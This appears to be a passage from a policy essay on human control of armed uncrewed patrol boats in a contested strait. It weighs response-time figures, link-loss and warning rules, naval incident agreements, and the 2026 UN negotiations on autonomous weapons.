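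The proposal's exemption for projectiles and its waivers are both broad. Ukraine has attacked Russian warships with uncrewed boats full of explosives, which are both vessels and munitions. A navy could therefore claim the exemption by treating every approaching uncrewed boat as a possible munition. The proposal also doesn't limit how long a waiver may last. A single waiver for the month-long patrol of 200 boats could cover all 72,000 encounters, including the roughly seven in which a boat wrongly opens fire. Congress could prevent this by making each waiver expire within days and apply only to a named area.

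Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a legal minimum of human control would make removing people a deliberate exception. This is the best argument for a minimum, because even under a rule with loopholes, someone would have to justify the exception and sign a waiver. Auditors could also check compliance from the time stamps in a weapon's records, although a rival navy would not see them.

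The group's other proposal might help more in the strait. Before the Pentagon awarded a contract, the supplier would have to provide a "model card" listing the conditions in which the system's performance drops and the missions it isn't certified for. A card for the patrol boat might show that testers had tried it against attack craft but never near a fishing fleet. A commander could use that information a week before the patrol, when there is still time to think.

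### Slower boats and earlier warnings

A navy can gain far more than five seconds by changing how its boats patrol. The figures below use the same assumptions as before, including the 55-second delay and the need to stop the other boat before it comes within 1 km.

| Change | Whole seconds left for a person | Can the other navy check it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | |
| One boat patrols at 10 knots | 100 | Yes, by radar |
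| Both boats patrol at 10 knots | 333 | Yes, by radar |
| The boats detect and classify each other at 10 km | 163 | Hardly |
| Both boats patrol at 10 knots and classify at 10 km | 819 | Only the speed |

Longer-range sensors can be installed without anyone else's consent, and they are as useful in war as in peace. But radar alone won't deliver the full benefit. If the radar detects a boat at 10 km but the camera can't identify it until 5 km, the operator gets an early alert and then has to wait. Better cameras or a small drone overhead would help, but they would cost money and add another link that can fail.

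Slowing a boat down requires no new equipment, and it gives a navy's operator more than twice as much time even if no other navy does the same. But a slow boat can't keep up with what it is shadowing and is easier to hit in battle, so few commanders would keep to 10 knots once a war had begun.

Keeping the boats apart also makes a close approach a warning sign. Suppose both navies agree to stay 2 km from each other's boats, and that nine in ten attackers cross that line anyway but only one in 20 harmless boats does. If one approaching boat in a hundred is attacking, a boat that crosses has about a 15 percent chance of being an attacker. That is high enough to justify waking a senior officer, but far below the 97 percent that would justify firing first under the harms assumed earlier. However, a rival could use the agreed distance to push the other side's boats out of water that both claim.

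Warnings work only if they go out early, because the rival's staff also need time to respond. Their link might take 20 seconds, judging the scene 15 and turning their boat 10, for a total of 45. In the original encounter, the first boat must fire within 82 seconds of detection. If its operator sees the picture after 30 seconds and immediately orders a warning, the warning goes out at 40 seconds and the rival's boat turns away at 85, three seconds too late. If the first boat itself broadcasts the warning on detection, the rival's boat can turn away at 45 seconds, with 37 to spare. Automation is useful here because a mistaken radio call does little harm.

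An uncrewed boat's sensors may register a warning shot as an attack. If the boat then returns fire automatically, the warning has started the exchange it was meant to prevent. A warning between uncrewed boats should therefore be a light, a siren or a radio message in a format that both sides' software can read.

### Holding fire when the link fails

The simplest rule is that a boat that loses contact may not shoot. It can turn for home and keep recording. Its owners may still lose it, and a rival who learns of the rule can jam a boat before sinking it. The rival can also jam the whole patrol so that it leaves, which would clear the strait without a shot. A navy that wants to stay there therefore needs relay aircraft or a crewed ship nearby.

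A rule that a drone must hold fire whenever it loses its link is a much greater handicap in a war, because the drone is useless on a jammed front line. A commander there has to rely on limits set beforehand, despite their weaknesses.

A weapon that is holding fire also must not be able to leave that state by accident. After the Tornado shoot-down, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Army put its Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. The later "ready" order defeated that safeguard and caused a Patriot missile to launch at Nathan White's jet. The patrol boat should therefore require separate commands to end the hold and to fire.

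An approval delayed a minute by jamming is also dangerous, because it may reach the boat after the other vessel has turned away. Each approval should therefore expire after a few seconds. Engineers can test all of this in harbor by unplugging the antenna. A rival can't inspect the software, but it can get some evidence of how the software behaves by watching whether a jammed boat turns around.

### Limits on targets, and on peacetime

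A navy could let its boats fire without human approval only at munitions. In the strait, this would remove nearly all the danger of starting a fight, because the other boat couldn't trigger the gun however close it came. Only a fast airborne object on a collision course could trigger it, and by then the other side has usually fired first. The boat would still need a person's approval to fire on a vessel that tried to ram it.

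The limit can't depend on speed alone. The Tornado was probably flying at about 230 meters per second when the Patriot crew mistook it for a missile, so a rule that covered everything faster than 200 meters per second would have included it. Requiring the target to be on course to hit the boat and within a kilometer or two of it would exclude nearly all aircraft.

Allowing the boat to fire only at uncrewed craft is a much weaker limit. A mistake would do less harm, since the shot should kill nobody, but the boat would still be firing first on another state's property. The software would also have to determine that nobody is aboard. If one in 20 vessels that appear empty carries a repair crew, even a system that identifies vessel types perfectly will fire on people in about one in 20 engagements.

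The rules could also differ between peace and war. In peacetime the boats would need approval for every shot at another vessel, and in wartime the government could allow them to attack a declared enemy's warships in a defined area. This would leave the boats more vulnerable in the first minutes of a surprise attack, when the peacetime rules would still apply. If a rival sank 20 boats before the government changed the orders, the navy would still have 180 of the 200 boats in its patrol.

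The switch from the peacetime rule should be controlled by someone accountable for the decision to go to war, because a local commander under pressure will be tempted to make it early. Boats out of contact would stay on the peacetime rule. A rival cannot check which rule is in force and may fear that the switch has already happened. In RAND's wargame, players changed the autonomy of their forces to show resolve, which would make that fear reasonable.

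### Agreements between navies

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a crewed version of this problem in the 1960s, when their ships and aircraft harassed each other and sometimes collided. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and to signal their maneuvers. It forbade mock attacks, including pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to review the incidents. In 2014, 21 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code with similar rules for unplanned encounters.

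Most of this would carry over to uncrewed boats. A boat can keep its gun stowed, leave its targeting radar off and stay outside an agreed distance, and software will follow such rules more consistently than a bored or angry crew. An agreement about where a gun points is easier to enforce than one about what the gun's program would do, because the other side can observe whether it is being followed. Such an agreement does not lengthen an encounter, but it makes a raised gun a clearer sign of intent. It would not hinder either side in a war, because both would drop it.

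The weak point of the 1972 rules is that they depend on someone on the bridge being able to talk. A crew that has come too close can apologize by radio, but an uncrewed boat can only send messages its programmers prepared. Extending the rules to these boats would require a standard set of machine-readable signals, such as "turning away", "steering failure" and "no contact with operator". The "no contact with operator" signal would be as useful to an attacker as to a nearby ship with no hostile intent, so a navy might want to send it only in peacetime.

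Marking uncrewed boats involves the same trade-off. If a light or radio code identified a boat as uncrewed, a rival would know that sinking it kills nobody. This might keep the response to an accident mild, but it might also invite an attack, since Lin-Greenberg's players became more willing to shoot when the target was a drone. A navy could falsely mark a crewed vessel as uncrewed, but that would put its own sailors at risk.

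Giving advance notice of patrols is easier. If a government announces that 20 uncrewed boats will cross the strait on Tuesday, the neighbor's staff don't have to wonder whether an attack has begun. Because the notice reveals details of the patrol, it suits patrols meant to show a peacetime presence better than those meant for surveillance.

A hotline would be useful in the hour after the first exchange, when one government wants to say that its software failed and the other has to decide whether to believe it. Sharing the boat's records quickly would make the claim more credible. A hotline can't stop the first exchange itself. In the fastest case worked through earlier, the boats would fire about 750 shots in a minute, if they had that many, and most officials would not have reached a telephone by then. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American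 fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. A written agreement would still settle little, because a navy could say that humans were involved even if its officers had written the firing rule a week earlier. The incident channel looks more useful for the strait, provided that it connects the officers who run the boats and works at night.

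### Two tiers of rules in Geneva

Most governments want a broader agreement than one between two navies. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons. Under the usual two-tier plan, states would prohibit the autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully and restrict the rest.

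Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross would prohibit any weapon whose effects its users can't adequately foresee or control, and any weapon designed or used to attack people directly. The second ban wouldn't cover the patrol boat, whose target is another empty boat. The first probably wouldn't either if the boat follows a simple rule, because the machine would behave predictably even in unpredictable traffic. The boat would fall into the restricted tier rather than the prohibited one, and its effect on the peace would depend on the restrictions.

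In September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted by consensus a list of elements for a future instrument. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes the weapons as combinations of arms and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair said shortly before the group adopted its report that this description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class, but not one that attacks a particular formation picked out by a person. On this reading the patrol boat would count even while its navy left the automatic setting off, which is sensible because a single software change may be enough to let it fire alone.

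The list also affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, traceability, predictability and reliability. It also covers only the law of armed conflict, whereas earlier text covered all international law. This may be the most important cut for the strait, because it leaves out the rules on when a state may use force at all.

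Türkiye joined the consensus with reservations that show how much autonomy the text could still allow. Its delegate said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, and that it permits autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". A boat that fires by itself at an approaching vessel could fit that description. The delegate also said that nothing in the text requires states to share source code or training data. Without them, an inspector might be unable to tell which of two identical boats was allowed to fire.

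### The vote and the review conference

On October 29, 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, passed a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports a vote of 163 to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, and nine states abstained, including China. A resolution the year before received 156 votes in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

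Such resolutions aren't binding, and voting for one is easier than committing to negotiate. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had explicitly said they were ready to move to negotiations. Seventy of them are parties to the convention, which makes them a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so any single party can block a decision.

The parties met in Geneva from November 16 for a review conference, held every five years. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the meeting instead ended early on Saturday,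 November 21, with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

A UN expert group will draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) described it as two more years of work on rules that could turn out to be optional. Both descriptions are accurate, because the group now has to produce an instrument, which it didn't before, but the states that dislike binding rules have kept their veto over it.

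### The case for binding rules and the case against

Supporters of a treaty mainly argue that time is short. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups ask for a treaty within a year, before armies come to depend on these weapons. Austria's delegate argued at a September meeting that if each country interprets existing law in its own way, the differences will weaken the law itself, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate added that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would accept one that mixes binding and voluntary parts.

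Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law fully applies and that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The delegate called human control important but said each state should choose its form. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatizing a technology that is still changing. China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a French analyst told Excélsior, but that position does not commit China to anything specific.

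The United States has made the most developed case against a treaty. According to the Bulgarian site Vesti, relaying Newsweek, it argued in a November 4 working paper that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that states can adopt and update voluntary rules faster, and that a treaty would create one set of rules for states that ratify it and another for everyone else. The United States also objects on principle. When it voted against a different resolution on military AI in 2025, it called UN attempts to decide the future of AI "a gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

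The claim about speed is hard to reconcile with the American proposal to spend five years on a voluntary instrument. The worry about two sets of rules is more serious. In a large war, a navy that had to wait for approval could lose to one that didn't. In the strait, though, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a treaty that required it would do the navy little harm even if the rival stayed out. A sensible instrument could therefore be strict about first shots in peacetime and looser about combat. The elements adopted in September are poorly suited to this because they deal only with the law of armed conflict.

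The United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. Such exchanges would be useful under either kind of instrument. If two navies explained what their boats do when the link fails, each could compare the other's explanation with what it sees at sea.

States that want more could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa wants negotiations but still argued in September against moving the talks, because the military powers take part in the convention. A stronger treaty elsewhere would not help in the strait unless both countries with navies there joined it. Those two countries don't have to wait until 2028 to make their own agreement. American and Soviet negotiators settled the 1972 agreement during the Cold War, in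 two rounds of talks less than eight months apart.
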